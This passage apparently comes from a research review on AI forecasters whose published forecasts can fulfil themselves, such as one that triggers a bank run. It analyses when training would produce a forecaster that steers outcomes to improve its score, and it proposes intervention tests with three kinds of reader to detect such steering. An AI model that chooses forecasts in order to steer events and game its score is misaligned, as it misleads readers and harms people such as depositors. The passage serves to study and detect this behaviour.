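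Friedl and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, when evaluators make predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable system becomes an evaluation simulator. But the proof assumes that the system's answer doesn't affect anything that in turn affects its score, so the result doesn't cover published forecasts. The lemma holds without this assumption.

### Is the honest forecaster simpler?

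Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect that training will tend to produce honest forecasts. An honest forecaster only has to calculate probabilities and report them, while one that maximises its expected score also has to work out which report would score best. On historical data this extra step never changes the answer, so a training method biased towards simple solutions should produce a forecaster without it.

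This argument seems right, but a forecaster may already do the extra work for another purpose. A general-purpose system that plans actions can compare the consequences of different choices, and it could use the same process to choose forecasts. The argument also doesn't determine what an honest forecaster will do when several forecasts would be correct. Unlike a score maximiser, an honest forecaster doesn't favour the forecast that leaves the least uncertainty, so something else must determine which one it gives.

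Rubi and Johannes describe another difference that historical data can't reveal. A forecaster could try to make the best forecast at the time, or to have the best score when the event is over. The two aims are equivalent if it can't act after forecasting. But a forecaster that also works as an agent might be able to make its earlier forecast come true, and only the second aim would give it a reason to do so.

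One commenter on the post objects that a forecaster would obviously consider each forecast on its own by default. Someone replying for the authors agrees that this is more likely than not, but points out that nothing in the training encourages it.

### Could a forecaster work out self-fulfilling answers for itself?

The obvious defence of training on past events is that it never rewards a self-fulfilling forecast, because nobody reads the training forecasts before the events are over.

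The objection is that a capable forecaster doesn't need to have caused a bank run to predict that its forecast could cause one. A language model can infer from text about bank runs, stock market panics and trusted experts that depositors will react to its forecast. Hudson's third route to manipulation depends on this kind of inference.

If a forecaster reads in a newspaper that a weak bank's depositors panic at any forecast of 0.5 or more, it can work out with a line of arithmetic that a forecast of 0.95 would fulfil itself. It is harder to establish that the forecaster would choose 0.95 because it scores better. Knowing how depositors react gives it two correct forecasts for the bank but no reason to prefer the one that causes a run. To choose that one, it must have learned to maximise the realised score or have some other preference for that forecast. Training on historical data neither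 rewards nor penalises such a preference.

### Testing whether a forecaster adapts to its influence

Two forecasters can have the same diagram and the same record on past events, so an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. By contrast, a rock that is the right size to block a pipe won't change if someone widens the pipe.

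The experimenter changes how one variable responds to its causes, lets the system learn about the change, then measures its policy. The experimenter then cuts the system's decision off from everything it affects and repeats the change. If the policy no longer responds, the system had been responding because of its decision's consequences. Cutting a variable off from its effects in a similar way tests whether the system values that variable for its own sake or as a means to something else. For example, a mouse that crosses ice to get cheese values its position only as a means if it would stop adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

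By this definition, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it can't adapt to a change it hasn't learned about. The training process that produced it usually is an agent, because training in a changed world would have produced a different policy. A newspaper would therefore have to retrain its forecaster with different readers to test it fully. If the forecaster is a language model, the newspaper should also describe different readers in the prompt, because the model might adapt without retraining.

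Adaptation alone doesn't reveal steering. If depositors' reactions change, the refitted forecast changes too, because a different share of banks fails. The newspaper could avoid this confusion by changing how strongly readers react while keeping the self-consistent forecast at 1/3:

| Readers' reaction | f(p) | Refitted forecast | Score-maximising forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the forecast | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
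| A high forecast makes failure more likely | 0.2 + 0.4p | 1/3 | 0 |
| A high forecast makes failure less likely | 0.467 − 0.4p | 1/3 | 0.37 |

A forecaster that announces 1/3 in all three cases isn't distorting its forecasts to improve its score, but one that announces 1/3, 0 and 0.37 almost certainly is. For the weak bank, the newspaper would also have to start training from several forecasts, because refitting from 0.95 and maximising the score lead to the same forecast.

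Kenton and colleagues also use their method to correct incentive diagrams. One example is the diagram for the recommender rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. If the designers trained that model on past clicks, a change in how users respond to posts will change the model, and then the recommender's policy. The original diagram shows only how the variables affect each other, so it misses this connection between the rules that govern them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if the rule for each variable other than the decision stays the same when the other rules change.

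Kenton and colleagues analyse a case relevant to Christiano's example of a system that chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. They treat the part that estimates rewards and the part that chooses actions as two agents. The estimator adapts when the world responds differently to actions, and the chooser then follows the new estimates. Neither part alone seems to be trying to influence the world, but if the modeller merges them into one agent, the diagram shows an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. This supports using the diagram that ends at the real score for a newspaper whose software estimates the score of each possible forecast and picks the one with the highest estimate.

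The proof that the method finds the right diagram assumes that systems respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can change every variable's rule. A forecaster that fails to adapt may just need more training.

A separate question is whether forecasts affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) studies how to detect this effect by intervention, in cases where the probability of an outcome depends on both the facts of the case and the prediction. If the newspaper found such an effect, it would know that it needs the published-forecast diagram, but not whether its forecaster exploits the effect.

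### What is known about language models?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains language models on forecasting tasks where their forecasts affect the outcomes used to score them, then measures whether the models steer those outcomes. The closest recent evidence is on whether language models recognise their own output, an ability that could help a forecaster account for its influence.

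*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that a language model in its first stage of training predicts text it can't affect, so it has no incentive to model the consequences of its output. Later training as an assistant changes this, because the model's own output becomes part of its later input.

Across several model families, models that had been through later stages of training were three to four times less uncertain about the next word or word fragment when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. To test whether this was only because some texts are easier to predict, five models were given the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model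 that had been through only the first stage of training didn't show it.

The effect doesn't require training a model on its own output. One 32-billion-parameter model showed the effect after its developers trained it on example answers, at first only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. Further training extended the effect to other text.

The models track how predictable each new piece of text is, and become more confident when it is more predictable. This may partly explain the effect, since a model's own text is mostly predictable to it, so the effect doesn't require an explicit belief that "I wrote this". The models could also report when somebody else had written the start of their answer, but they used a different internal mechanism to do so.

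A forecaster that steers a bank would also have to predict how depositors will react to each possible forecast, compare the resulting scores and choose the forecast that scores best. Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test any of these steps. The test with three kinds of reader would cover them, and it would need only a simulated bank.
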